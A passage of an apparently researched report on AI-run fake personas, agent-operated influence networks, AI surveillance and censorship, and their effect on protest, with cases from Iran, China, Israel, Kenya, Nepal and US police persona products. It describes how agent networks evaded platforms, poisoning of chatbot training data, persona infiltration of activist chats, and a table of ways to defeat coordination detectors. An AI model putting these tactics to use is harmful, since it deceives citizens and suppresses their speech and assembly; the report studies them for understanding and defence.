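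The companies that sell such services are also automating, but slowly. GoLaxy has ties to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and has sold systems for monitoring public opinion since at least 2009. In August 2025, The New York Times reported on internal GoLaxy documents that describe experiments with systems that automatically write and post comments, repost content and like posts. According to Ohlberg, the fake accounts in the files were at an early stage and did not yet seem to be running sophisticated campaigns. The company had trouble creating personas on Facebook and was short of money.

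The operators of the campaign against American data centres had similar ambitions, according to OpenAI's June 2026 threat report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*. One of their work reports recommended building Facebook personas with believable daily lives, keeping spare accounts and separating the accounts' activity so that the platform would not connect them. The operators posed as mothers, students and clerks. Most of the posts that OpenAI found drew little or no response. OpenAI's models refused to write attacks on Li Ying, a dissident known as Teacher Li.

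### Networks run by agents

In September 2026 The New York Times reported that operators in Iran, China and Israel had begun using AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, to run whole networks of fake accounts. According to ChinaTechNews' *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), a summary of the investigation, the operators combined openly available Chinese models with hundreds of agents, which opened accounts, posted and coordinated across Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. American officials and security researchers said that the Iranian and Chinese efforts had state backing, while private companies were behind two Israeli ones.

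The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans, shared memes that criticised Republicans, and tagged journalists and politicians. Nearly 80,000 people followed them. This is almost certainly the Iranian network of 35 accounts and 79,400 followers that Meta removed, because the numbers and tactics match. Meta said the operators managed meme pages and made some of their content with AI, but it didn't say that agents ran the accounts, and two or three people could run 35 accounts without them. American officials may have had evidence that Meta lacked, or there may have been many more accounts on other platforms.

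Officials said little about the Chinese network except that it had experimented with the same approach. The largest network the summary describes belonged to IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. IntelEye used a DeepSeek model to control thousands of accounts that responded to posts about Israel's coming elections. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, called this a safety experiment and admitted that the company should have told the platforms about it. Meta said it had found and removed most of the accounts.

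IntelEye's experiment is the closest of these cases to the one that concerns Marta, since thousands of automated accounts talked to people about their own country's politics, but there is no evidence that a government was behind it. Governments that ran or backed agent networks aimed them at foreigners, as did the operators of nearly all the networks in Meta's August report. The previous edition, the *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), includes a case of domestic activity in Pakistan that made wide use of AI.

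Foreign operations can show whether the technology works, but they are a poor guide to how well it would work at home. A team in Tehran that poses as a student in Atlanta can get the slang or the weather wrong, and it has to hide where it is. A government posing as its own citizens has neither problem, although those citizens may be quicker to suspect it.

### Whether anyone has seen a swarm

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, published in October 2026, finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. This finding and the Times report from a month earlier could both be right. The Iranian network was small, as far as Meta could see. IntelEye's was large, but by the company's own account it was an experiment to test what poorly protected models would do. According to the public descriptions, agents opened accounts and coordinated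 posts. The descriptions don't show personas that remembered people for months or changed their approach when an argument failed, the abilities that would matter most for persuading someone like Marta.

Much of the documented use of AI resembles office work. Renée DiResta, who studies influence operations, reports in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that Iranian state propagandists used Anthropic's model Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns and to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT tidy up reports, and a member of the data-centre campaign had it format lists of usernames. DiResta thinks AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but that it remains an open question whether they influence public opinion.

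A lack of clear evidence is less reassuring about domestic operations than about foreign ones. Nearly everything outsiders know comes from companies that found the accounts on their own platforms, from users who revealed their operations to an American chatbot, or from leaks. A government that ran personas on a national platform, using a model on its own computers, would not show up in the first two sources. The Zhanggong emails became public only because someone leaked them, about a decade after commentators started work.

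Another, less worrying explanation for the lack of domestic cases is that governments able to arrest organisers, delete posts and order civil servants to comment may have little use for thousands of invented citizens. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* predicts that mixed teams of people and software will come first, and these would suit such governments better.

### Reading everything, and deleting some of it

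The clearest evidence of governments using AI at home concerns surveillance. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents. According to Axios' summary of the findings, *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), a consultant working for Mali's security authorities used Claude to build a system that collected data from mobile operators and compiled dossiers on people. In China, a single intelligence office for religious affairs replaced many teams of analysts and produced thousands of investigations a month. The security company Recorded Future (2026) judges that AI surveillance probably helped Iran to suppress unrest violently in January 2026.

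Surveillance could keep Marta at home more reliably than fake neighbours. In the example based on Jehiel and Leduc's model, she needed a crowd of 10,000 because the police could detain 200 people. If software let the police identify people from phone records and punish 2,000 of them over the following weeks, she would need a crowd of 100,000, a fifth of the city. The government would have raised the crowd size she needs without changing anyone's estimate of turnout.

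The same ability to read millions of posts makes censorship cheaper and more precise. Chinese censors have tended to tolerate complaints and delete whatever might bring people together, so they have to tell the two apart. A list of banned words either misses a call to protest written as an invitation to a "collective walk" or deletes harmless posts about walking as well. A language model can use the context to judge which is which. The users of some Chinese accounts that OpenAI banned in June 2026 had asked ChatGPT for risk assessments of protests and crowd movements in Shanghai, and for the design of a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send out alerts. ChatGPT gave general advice about storing data but no ideas for collecting it. GoLaxy and other Chinese companies say that DeepSeek's models have already improved their monitoring systems. Speed would help the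 censors most, because many reposts on Weibo come within an hour of the original. If a model deleted the post about Saturday within a minute, there would be few reposts for personas to bury.

State text can also reach people through chatbots. Schroeder and colleagues describe "LLM grooming", in which an operator fills the web with text so that companies will train their models on it. Their example is the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which copies the same articles across hundreds of websites. Few people visit these sites and they are awkward to read, apparently because they are meant for the programs that collect text for AI companies. Personas' posts could serve the same purpose. If Marta asked a chatbot whether people in her city supported the protest, and it found little except posts by personas like the bus driver, it might tell her that they did not. She would not see the profiles that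 might have made her suspicious. Training is too slow to affect what a model knows about this Saturday, but a chatbot that searches the web could pick up posts from the same day. An incumbent with power over the company can shape a chatbot's answers directly. China, for example, has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023.

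## AI personas inside activist groups

A regime can fill public feeds with personas and still know nothing about what people plan in private. Suppose a friend adds Marta to a closed chat of 30 people who plan to be in the square on Saturday. Everyone in the chat can see that the others plan to go, so it gives her the common knowledge that her feed can't. In Cabrera and colleagues' simulations, an opinion could survive in close-knit communities after it had lost everywhere else. A regime therefore has a reason to want personas in the chat too.

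### How suspicion weakens a group

A persona in an activist group's chat could tell the police when and where the group plans to meet. It could also do harm without reporting anything, because people who suspect an informer behave differently.

Members have more reason to fear an informer in a larger group. If Marta thinks each member has a 2 percent chance of being an informer, human or AI, she will put the chance of at least one among the other 29 at 44 percent. In a group of five, she would put it at 8 percent, so she might share things there that she would never write to the larger group.

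Suspicion also undoes common knowledge. In Chwe's example, Ana, Ben and Carlo revolt because each is certain that the other two will join. If Ana gives each of the others a 10 percent chance of being an informer, she is only 81 percent sure that both are genuine. If she needs to be 90 percent sure, she stays at home. Ben and Carlo reason the same way, so nobody revolts, although all three are willing.

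A wary group also grows more slowly. If ten people start an open chat and every member brings in three newcomers a week, it has 2,560 members after four weeks. If each member brings in only one person they know well each week, it has 160.

Attempts to find the informer can split the group. Suppose one of the 30 members is a persona, and the others are good at spotting personas: they would catch one 80 percent of the time and wrongly suspect only one genuine member in ten. On average, they will suspect nearly four people, about three of them innocent. If they expel everyone they suspect, they lose about three genuine supporters, and probably some of those people's friends.

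### What the Stasi's informers did to trust

East Germany had one of the densest networks of human informers in history. Its secret police, the Stasi, had about 189,000 informers in 1989, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of the German Federal Archives. That is roughly one for every 90 residents. The Stasi also had about 85,000 regular employees in the 1980s. Most informers were ordinary people who kept their jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. A bad report could cost someone a university place or a promotion, and the regime often punished relatives too.

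Historians have long argued that Stasi informers destroyed trust, but the Stasi may simply have placed more informers where people were already distrustful. To address this, *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) compares neighbouring counties on either side of Stasi district borders, using surveys that followed people who had lived there before the Berlin Wall fell. Each district office decided how to watch its territory, while nearly all other policy came from Berlin, so these counties had much the same rules but often different numbers of informers. The number of informers was not related to earlier differences between the counties, such as turnout or unemployment in 1933, which makes it more likely that the informers caused any later differences.

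The average East German county had about 38 active Stasi informers per 10,000 residents. Another 14 per 10,000 lowered people's trust in strangers by about a tenth of a standard deviation in 2003 and 2008, more than a decade after the Stasi was dissolved. The same increase made people 4.5 percentage points less likely to say they would vote, and less interested in politics.

The loss of trust was lasting but fairly small. The study measured it in a democracy, after the informing had ended, so the loss may have been much greater in the 1980s. The study didn't measure protest. The Stasi's informers in Leipzig did not stop the Monday marches.

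### More secret police and more protest in Poland

Evidence from communist Poland suggests that surveillance can backfire. Hager and Krakowski (2022), in *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, used declassified records to count the secret police officers in 297 municipalities of Upper Silesia, in southern Poland. They compared these numbers with 276 protests, mostly strikes, that the independent trade union Solidarity and its allies organised there between 1980 and 1986. Each additional officer was associated with 0.09 standard deviations more protest, and with 0.16 when they compared each municipality with itself in other years. Having more officers was also associated with less sabotage, which Hager and Krakowski measured by how little people achieved during "voluntary" Saturday work that was in practice compulsory.

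Police tend to go where they expect trouble, so the protests may have attracted the officers. Comparing a municipality with itself over time rules out permanent differences between places, but not changes such as a factory's workers becoming angrier in 1981, which could lead to both strikes and more police. Hager and Krakowski therefore used the Church's appointments of priests. In the early years of the regime, the secret police had pressured some Catholic priests into spying, and these priests helped to recruit other informers. The Church decided where priests served, so whether a town had one who would give in was largely a matter of chance. Towns with such priests had more officers and, in the original analysis, more protest.

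That last result has not held up well. In a correction, Hager and Krakowski (2024) reported leaving the control variables out of one of the two stages of the calculation. With the controls in both, the estimated effect on protest fell to about a quarter of its original size and was no longer statistically significant, while the effect on sabotage remained. They note that the corrected analysis has few observations and that they have other evidence. Still, the Polish study is now much better evidence that police and protest were correlated than that one caused the other.

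*Preventing Dissent* (Choulis, Escribà-Folch and Mehrl, 2024), a broader comparison, points the other way. It covers 111 non-democratic countries between 1962 and 2010 and finds less protest when a country had a secret police force than when it did not. The difference was larger than the drop in protest in Poland when communism ended. But the study records only whether such a force existed, and its definition also required the force to use methods such as arbitrary arrest and torture, so the effect of informers alone could be much smaller.

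The results may all be right, because the studies compare different things. Poland had a secret police force throughout, so Hager and Krakowski could only compare places with more and fewer officers. A secret police force might reduce protest across a country even if most protest occurs where the force is largest. Lichter and colleagues measured trust in strangers, but strikers in Upper Silesia were mostly joining people they worked with. About a quarter of the region's population belonged to Solidarity in 1981. Hager and Krakowski suspect that without such an organisation, anger at the police might have produced only a few spontaneous protests.

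They also found that suspicion sometimes pushed people into open opposition. When Kazimierz Świtoń joined a Catholic society in Katowice that hosted an opposition group, members thought he was an agent and asked him to prove himself by joining a public hunger strike. He did, and they let him in. At the Katowice steelworks, a union leader's colleagues suspected him after he met with managers. He cleared his name by publicly demanding that the Communist Party's management resign. In Kuran's terms, being taken for an informer had become worse for their reputations than opposing the regime.

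### Personas for sale to the police

Human informers need handlers to persuade them to cooperate and meet them in secret. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, the Stasi department that watched churches and the political underground had about 1,500 informers in autumn 1989 and just over 200 officers running them, or about seven informers per officer. AI personas don't need persuading or secret meetings, so one officer could oversee many of them while each kept up conversations for months.

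The New York company Massive Blue already sells police AI personas that talk to suspects by text message and on social media. *This ‘College Protester’ Isn't Real*, a 2025 article by 404 Media, published with support from Wired and based on dozens of public records requests, reported that police departments near the Mexican border were paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for the product, called Overwatch. Its intended targets included drug and human traffickers, but also "college protesters" and "radicalized" political activists. One persona in the company's sales material was a lonely, divorced activist called Heidi, according to Malwarebytes' *The AI chatbot cop squad is here*.

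Liberty Nation's *Overwatch AI Personas Go Undercover for Cops Online* reports, quoting Wired, that Pinal County in Arizona bought a package of up to 50 personas. If one officer could run all 50, that would be about seven times the number of informants a Stasi handler managed. Nobody has published how many officers supervise the personas or how convincing they are. The county's deputy sheriff told a public hearing that giving details would "tip our hand to the bad guys".

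404 Media found that the personas had not led to any known arrests by the summer of 2024. A year later, Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots* reported that six months of use by Pinal County's sheriff, at a cost of nearly half a million dollars, had still led to no arrests. This counts against Overwatch as a tool for catching traffickers, but it is weaker evidence about monitoring activists, because protest is legal in the United States and police who only wanted to know a group's plans would have no reason to arrest anyone.

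The lack of arrests has not stopped companies from marketing AI personas to police. In August 2026, Here & Now's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* described a company offering them to departments across the country. The First Amendment protects speech and assembly, including most of what student protesters do. None of these reports describes an activist group accepting a persona as a member, so we don't know whether the personas police can buy could do what Stasi informers did.

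Even in a democracy, some targets have a lot to lose. 404 Media noted that the Trump administration had revoked the visas of hundreds of students, many of whom had protested against Israel's war in Gaza. A foreign student who fears losing her visa may leave a planning chat before anyone arrests her.

### Keeping personas out

A group can shut out AI personas by admitting only people whom a member knows in person. This would have been little use against the Stasi, whose informers were the members' friends and colleagues. A hunger strike like Świtoń's would also exclude personas, which have no bodies, though a determined police agent could have gone without food for a few days. Even ordinary meetings would eventually expose a persona, because it would miss every one.

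Personas can still pose as people the group already knows. Chinese operators, for example, have copied a dissident's name and picture. A group that fears this would need a way to check identities online. An officer could also attend a meeting in a persona's name, but would then be doing work the software was meant to replace.

In-person vouching is a serious drawback for a movement that needs to grow quickly, judging by the difference between 160 and 2,560 members. It suits a congregation or a union branch, which can use it to protect its core group. Marta, who has confided only in her husband, might never have heard of a chat that required a member to vouch for her.

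Exposure may also make members angrier. Hager and Krakowski used software to analyse 62 testimonies by Polish dissidents and found that anger was the emotion most closely linked to surveillance. In 1989 students at a polytechnic conference in Upper Silesia caught an agent taking photographs. One of them gave him a card with the names and pictures of every member of the local independent student association, then threw him out.

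Hager and Krakowski think that surveillance has to be fairly visible, comprehensive and continuous to provoke protest. They expect digital surveillance to provoke less of it because people can't see it, can escape it by going offline, and don't have to wonder which of their friends is an informer. The last reason doesn't apply to AI personas, which are informers. But if members discovered a persona, they may find it easier to forgive each other for being fooled by a machine than to forgive a friend who betrayed them, and they would clearly have the government to blame.

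### A hidden persona and a rumoured one

A persona that nobody detects doesn't reduce trust. Marta's chat would carry on as before, and its members would tell the persona things they would hide if they were suspicious. The government could use this information to close the square on Saturday or detain the organisers on Friday. But each time the police arrived unusually well prepared, the members would have more reason to think that someone was informing on them. So a government can't often act on what it learns without giving up the persona's secrecy.

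A rumour that personas are present gives the government no information, but it costs almost nothing to spread and also harms groups that no persona has joined. The FBI understood this in 1970, when one of its memos recommended more interviews with American dissidents to increase their paranoia and persuade them that there was an agent behind every mailbox. The memo became public after burglars took files from an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, in 1971.

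The Stasi study cannot show how much of the lost trust came from informers' reports and how much from people's awareness of informers. East Germans in districts with more informers were more likely to ask to see their files after 1992, so they had probably noticed some of the difference, but this is only a correlation across a handful of districts. If awareness caused most of the loss, a regime might reduce trust as much with a few well-publicised AI personas as with thousands of hidden ones.

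However, people who assume that someone is listening may stop trying to hide. Students in Katowice put their names on public noticeboards, reasoning that it would then be hard to conspire against them. According to secret police reports from the time, informers at the university had become less important and were sending in far fewer denunciations. Organizing openly takes courage, and a regime can defeat it by arresting everyone on the noticeboard.

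Suspicion also matters less once a crowd has formed. The Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv's *Stasi raus es ist aus*, a collection of documents on the end of the Stasi, describes how the Stasi had made people feel that it was everywhere and all-powerful. Citizens began to occupy its offices anyway in December 1989. Someone marching with 70,000 others doesn't need to know whether the man beside her is an informer, because he makes the crowd look bigger either way.

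## How protests have formed despite online manipulation

Since 2024, large crowds in Kenya, Iran and Uganda have protested against governments that have had coordinated accounts defending them online. In Nepal, the government blocked social media platforms instead, and the prime minister resigned five days later.

### Kenya's hashtags

In June 2024 Kenya's parliament was debating a finance bill that would have raised taxes on everyday goods. Young Kenyans campaigned against it under the hashtag #RejectFinanceBill2024. They marched in Nairobi on Tuesday 18 June, in many more towns that Thursday, and across the country the following Tuesday, when a crowd broke into parliament and police opened fire. As with the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig in 1989, people could use the turnout at each march to judge how many might come to the next.

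Coordinated accounts on X took the government's side. Before the march on parliament, the network that DFRLab studied used #LiesVsFacts to argue that critics had misunderstood the bill. After President William Ruto withdrew the bill and protesters went on to demand his resignation, the network switched to #RutoOurPresident and #LetsDialogueNow. Other posts used images, probably AI-generated, of protesters waving Russian flags or men kissing at a march to suggest that Russia or gay activists were behind the unrest.

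The campaign was crude. Seven accounts posted the same thread within three minutes, and most of the hashtags peaked on their first day and collapsed on their second. #RutoOurPresident drew about 2,500 engagements from some 450 accounts in four and a half hours on 28 June, while the main protest hashtags drew millions, although that figure includes views. At least 29 of the accounts appeared to be working with a Kenyan marketing firm that hires influencers, and some had also advertised flour and a supermarket chain. DFRLab did not establish who paid for the political posts.

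These hashtags were about the bill and the protesters' motives, not low turnout, so anyone who read them learned that protests were taking place. Kenya is good evidence that clumsy persuasion can fail, but it has little bearing on whether a government can make protesters look scarce. AI was used to make pictures, and nobody reported personas that held conversations.

Protesters returned on 25 June 2025, the anniversary of the march on parliament. Anger had grown that month after Albert Ojwang, a teacher and blogger, died in police custody. People already knew the date, so flooding hashtags could not hide it from them. The communications regulator ordered television and radio stations to stop live coverage, which would have let the whole country see the same crowd at once. A court soon suspended the order. At least 16 people died that day, and more than 30 died on 7 July, the anniversary of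 a pro-democracy protest in 1990.

### Nepal's ban

In late August 2025 Nepal's government gave foreign social media companies a week to register. On 4 September it blocked 26 platforms, including Facebook, WhatsApp and YouTube. TikTok and the messaging app Viber had registered and stayed online, according to CJR's *Discord in Nepal* (2025).

Young Nepalis were already angry. Posts about the extravagant lives of politicians' children had dominated social media for weeks under the hashtag #NepoKids, Business Standard reported. In The News Minute's *Meet the 'brain rot' generation that toppled the government in Nepal*, Tanuja Pandey, one of the protest organisers, said her generation had been following similar trends in Indonesia and the Philippines. They had therefore seen young people elsewhere act on the same complaint.

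Much of the organising took place on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. The first message on a server called Youths Against Corruption was "Test", posted at 9.35 pm on 7 September, the night before the main march, according to Green European Journal's *Online Against an Offline State*. Discord was on the list of blocked platforms in Kharel's *Lessons from Nepal on the High Cost of Controlling Online Expression* (2025), so members had to get around the ban to join. Firstpost reported that sign-ups for VPNs, which can bypass such bans by disguising where a user is connecting from, rose by 6,000 percent in three days. Without knowing the usual number of sign-ups, we can't tell how many people that was. Some also used Bitchat, which passes messages between nearby phones without the internet (AFP, *From Discord to Bitchat, tech at the heart of Nepal protests*, 2025).

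The ban may have helped the organisers in a way that no post could, because millions of people lost the same services on the same day and each knew that the others had too. They could not be sure that anyone would march, but they did not have to guess whether others were annoyed. It is hard to say how much the ban added to the anger over corruption, and Business Standard asked whether the ban alone could have caused such outrage.

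On 8 September police fired on the crowd in Kathmandu. The government lifted the ban that night, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned the next day as rioters burned government buildings. At least 51 people had died by 12 September. After Oli resigned, members of the Discord server voted for Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, to lead the country, and she became interim prime minister. Anyone with a link could join the server, so nobody knows how many of the voters were Nepalis, or whether all of them were people. But accounts of the uprising describe a ban and then gunfire, with no campaign of fake citizens, so Nepal is mainly a test of visible censorship.

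### Iran's blackout

On 28 December 2025, after Iran's currency had lost much of its value, shopkeepers in Tehran's Grand Bazaar closed their shops in protest. Anyone walking past could see for themselves that the shops were closed. Protests soon reached about 200 towns and cities in all 31 provinces, according to the *IRN Country Bulletin Protests of December 2025 to January 2026*, and demands for economic help turned into demands for an end to the regime. The crowds grew sharply on 8 January, after Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last shah, had called on people to protest together. His call gave people a shared date, as an anniversary does.

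Several groups reported fake accounts working for the regime during these weeks. Iran International's *Iran-linked influence campaign targeted Western debate on uprising* (2026) reports that Golden Owl, an open-source intelligence group, identified more than 7,500 X accounts in a network it considered state-aligned. FDD's *Iranian Influence Operation Floods X With Anti-Protest Messaging* (2026) describes a network that sympathised with people's economic hardship while discrediting the protests and intimidating participants. Cyabra's *Exposing Online Manipulation Behind Iran’s Anti-Protest Campaign* estimates that 25 percent of the X profiles discussing the protests were fake. None of the three publishers is neutral, since Iran International is an opposition broadcaster, FDD is a Washington think tank that campaigns against the regime, and Cyabra sells software for detecting fake accounts.

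Even if Cyabra's estimate is right, there was only one fake profile for every three real ones, whereas in the dilution model it took 0.59 per citizen to stall a protest. The model also assumed that citizens saw the fake profiles. Iran had blocked X for years, so Iranians needed a VPN to read it, and from the evening of 8 January almost nobody in the country could get online. Posts on X after that reached foreigners, Iranians abroad and the few people with illegal satellite terminals. Much of the campaign was therefore probably meant for foreign audiences, as was the agent-run Iranian network that posed as Americans.

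Supporters of the protests faked material too. *AI-created Iran protest videos gain traction* (Chopra, 2026) reported that the monitoring company NewsGuard had found seven AI-generated videos from both sides, with about 3.5 million views in total. One showed women smashing a car belonging to the Basij, the regime's volunteer militia. DW examined another, of a huge pro-government rally, in which a person seemed to walk out of a flag. With the internet down, people in Iran could do little to correct either video.

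The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026) cites credible reports that violence escalated soon after the government cut the internet, mobile phones and landlines. On 9 January the National Security Council reportedly ordered security forces to crush the protests "without any restraint". The government put the number of dead at 3,117. A human rights organisation that the UN investigators consider credible counted more than 7,000, and some estimates exceed 30,000.

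The blackout hid the size of the crowds elsewhere, but it also hid how many protesters the security forces were shooting. Some of those who went out on 9 January may not have known what had happened the night before. The government's violence may therefore have deterred fewer people, as Jehiel and Leduc's reasoning about hidden crowds would suggest.

By mid-January the crackdown had ended most of the protests, but students demonstrated from 21 February, when a new university term began and families were holding the customary memorials 40 days after the January deaths. Protests broke out again in November. *Iran’s Truckers Defy Official Denials as Strikes Spread* (Galestan, 2026) lists several cities where lorry drivers were on strike for a second day. Galestan writes for an exiled opposition coalition, which has an interest in making the strike look large.

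### Shutdowns and force

Before Uganda's 2021 election, Facebook removed a network of accounts linked to the country's information ministry. Two days before the January 2026 election, when no one had yet protested, the government suspended public internet access. Protests over alleged fraud began on 16 January and lasted five days.

| Uprising | Restriction on communication | Deaths | Outcome for the government |
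|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, 2024 | Internet slowed on 25 June, for disputed reasons | About 60 | Withdrew the bill and survived |
| Kenya, 2025 | Ban on live broadcasts, soon suspended | About 50 | Survived |
| Nepal, 2025 | 26 platforms blocked before the protests | At least 51 | Fell |
| Uganda, 2026 | Internet cut before the election | About 30 | Survived |
| Iran, winter 2025–26 | Near-total blackout at the peak | 3,117 by the official count, over 7,000 by others | Survived, but protests resumed |

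All four governments used force, and three of them blocked platforms or cut off the internet. A shutdown also silences the government's own fake accounts, so the Iranian and Ugandan authorities would have had a reason to leave the internet on if they had trusted those accounts to keep people at home. Their decision to shut it down suggests that they did not think online commentary was enough when their survival was in question.

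This does not show that commentary is useless, because by then Iran's government was facing crowds that people could see from their windows. A government might use personas in quiet months and a shutdown in an emergency. The campaigns in these countries were also mostly crude or aimed abroad. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* gives Ethiopia as an example of online influence becoming part of an organised, state-led strategy, which is closer to the scenario in the models. But a list of uprisings includes such a country only if an uprising breaks out there.

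### Protests that never happened

When a government prevents a protest, there is no crowd to film. Suppose people in 100 cities are angry enough to protest, and the government runs AI personas in all of them. Whether the personas stop 90 of the protests or none, every protest that journalists report on will be one the personas failed to stop. Studying uprisings can therefore show that prevention sometimes fails, but not how often it works.

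Researchers could look for prevented protests by collecting every call to protest, including those that nobody answered, before censors delete it, as King, Pan and Roberts did with Chinese posts. They could then compare the share of calls that produced a crowd in places where people saw many AI personas with the share in places where they saw few. The comparison would be fair only if something unrelated to unrest had caused the difference in exposure.

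A platform's purge of fake accounts might provide such a difference, if the company chose the date for its own reasons. Suppose a network covers 400 towns, each with a 2 percent chance of a protest in any week, for a total of about eight protests a week. If removing the network raised the chance to 3 percent, there would be about 12. After two weeks, there would be 24 protests instead of 16, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in five. After eight weeks, there would be 96 instead of 64, which chance would rarely produce. Protests in one town often set off others, so a real study would need longer still, and the platform would have to disclose which towns the accounts had reached.

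Repeated surveys could also help. If list experiments showed that more people were willing to protest, while the same people's estimates of turnout fell and no protest took place, it would be plausible that a protest had been prevented. The best evidence may come only after a regime has fallen, because secret police files record gatherings that people planned and then abandoned. A future archive might also show which personas the regime was using at the time.

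### Fake Iranians calling for revolt

Personas can also pose as a regime's opponents. Citizen Lab's *We Say You Want a Revolution* (2025) describes a network of 53 X accounts, which it calls PRISONBREAK, that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. Almost all the accounts were created in 2023, but 99.5 percent of their posts came after the start of 2025. The researchers thought an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working closely with one, was most likely behind the network, but they could not prove this.

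During Israel's war with Iran in June 2025, the network encouraged people to shout "Death to Khamenei" from their balconies at eight each evening. It posted at least nine videos that supposedly showed neighbourhoods doing so, and each got 20,000 to 60,000 views. In three cases, the accounts reposted a video that someone else had posted days earlier and implied that they had filmed it where they lived. The network was trying to fake evidence that people's neighbours were already taking part, which is the evidence Marta lacks.

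On 23 June Israel bombed Tehran's Evin Prison, where Iran holds many political prisoners. While the strikes were reportedly still under way, the network posted an AI-generated video of the prison gate exploding, and several international news outlets republished it as real. Half an hour later, the network began telling residents to go to the prison and free the inmates, saying the area was safe. Most of these posts got almost no response, although one had 46,000 views. No crowd freed the prisoners, and security forces took control of the prison that afternoon.

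In theory, it should be easier to exaggerate a small protest with fake opponents than to play it down with fake loyalists, because each fake opponent changes the protesters' apparent share far more. Suppose Marta can see 1,000 people online and 60 of them, or 6 percent, say they are protesting. The government would have to add 200 loyal personas to lower the figure to 5 percent, while someone who wants an uprising would have to add only 11 protesting ones to raise it to 7 percent.

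A short deception might also be enough to start a protest. In Granovetter's example where the riot stopped at one person, a single convincing fake rioter beside the instigator would set off the whole crowd. When he instead gave the crowd thresholds for joining that followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 points, participation stalled at about 4 percent. In a city of half a million, about 2,000 personas posing as protesters would push participation past that point, if everyone saw them and took them for citizens. With a standard deviation of 11 points, it would take about 10,000.

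A fake crowd can draw a real one only if people believe in it until others arrive, though, and they can usually check. Someone who opens her window at eight and hears silence knows that the video did not come from her street. The first people to reach Evin would have found guards and no crowd. If the police arrest anyone who was deceived into going to such a place, that person's friends will be slower to answer the next call to protest, even a genuine one.

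PRISONBREAK was also small, and most Iranians probably never saw it, so its failure is weak evidence about what a larger network could do. The protests six months later started in the bazaar, over the currency, and nothing in Citizen Lab's findings connects them to the network.

### Presenters the police cannot arrest

Dissidents have also used AI openly. In *Synthetic dissidents*, Malý and Staunæs describe Operación Retuit, which Venezuelan journalists launched after the disputed 2024 presidential election, when appearing on camera had become dangerous. Two AI-generated presenters, La Chama and El Pana, read out news that journalists had gathered and checked. Belarusian opposition figures introduced a chatbot "candidate", Yas Gaspadar, before a tightly controlled election, and the exiled opposition leader Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya pointed out that the regime could not arrest the chatbot.

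These characters are not AI personas in this report's sense, because their creators do not pretend that they are real people. The characters protect the people who write their words. Malý and Staunæs think they protect speech more than they help people coordinate. A possible reason, based on the threshold models, is that a presenter who does not exist can't promise to be in the square on Saturday or add to the number of citizens who have dared to speak. It can still report that 10,000 people marched in the next city, and news like this on Weibo seems to have spread protests between Chinese cities. Whether Marta believes the report depends on what she thinks of the journalists behind it, and she doesn't know who they are.

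### Calling all dissent fake

Malý and Staunæs warn that regimes could run fake opposition avatars or claim that all dissent is artificial. Exposed influence operations make that claim easier to believe. In January 2026, much of the material about Iran from fake accounts promoted Pahlavi, according to an article carried by Magzter, while other fake accounts repeated the government's line that the United States and Israel had organised the unrest. An Iranian official repeating that line could cite PRISONBREAK as a real example.

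But governments make such accusations even when no operation has been exposed. The Kenyan accounts blamed Russia and used fabricated pictures as proof. Exposing a real operation therefore adds credibility to an accusation the government would have made anyway, and how much it adds depends on the listener. Someone who marched on 8 January, or heard the crowd from home, is unlikely to think the protesters were bots. Someone in a quiet town during the blackout had much less evidence to judge by. The accusation probably does more to keep an uprising from spreading than to shrink a crowd that has already gathered.

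Iran's authorities also used real people to discredit the protests. A witness told the UN Human Rights Council's investigators that officials had refused to hand over bodies for burial at a known place unless families agreed to say that terrorists had killed their relatives. Another said that security forces made families claim that the dead had belonged to the Basij. Marta would find such a story more convincing from a neighbour she has known for years than from any persona.

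## Proving that a person online is real

Marta can judge whether to believe her neighbour because she has known him for years. She knows the strangers in her feed only from what they show her, and a persona can copy all of it, from the profile picture to the complaint about the buses. To know how many real people agree with her, she needs a sign that a persona cannot easily fake.

### Looking for accounts that act together

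Researchers often look for groups of accounts that behave too much alike, because a single fake account may look normal. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) linked Twitter accounts by similarities that are rare among independent people, such as using the same images, sequences of hashtags or patterns of timing. It found coordinated networks in several settings, including the Hong Kong protests and the Syrian civil war.

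A language model can remove most of these traces. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) inserted invented campaigns into real messages from up to 195 Telegram channels and tested whether detectors could find them. Each fake channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus a few that pushed the campaign's claim.

| What the detector compares | Campaigns it caught | What defeated it |
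|---|---|---|
| Wording | Channels that copied the same text | Rewording each post |
| Timing | Channels that posted within five minutes of each other | Spreading posts over six hours |
| Links | Channels that shared a web address | Leaving the address out |
| Meaning | Channels that pushed the claim four times a day, even in two languages | Pushing a vague claim once a day |

A government could evade the other detectors without weakening its campaign, but it would have to make the campaign quieter to evade the one that compares meaning. A quiet campaign may still be enough for an incumbent, because the student only has to tell Marta once that none of his friends are going.

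To catch eight out of ten quiet channels that each wrote in its own voice, the detector also had to flag about 32 of the 195 real channels. Most of these false alarms were channels that already sounded alike, such as those that relay the same news agencies. The detector wrongly flagged about 30 percent of the real channels in some political groups and 2 percent or less in others, although some groups were very small.

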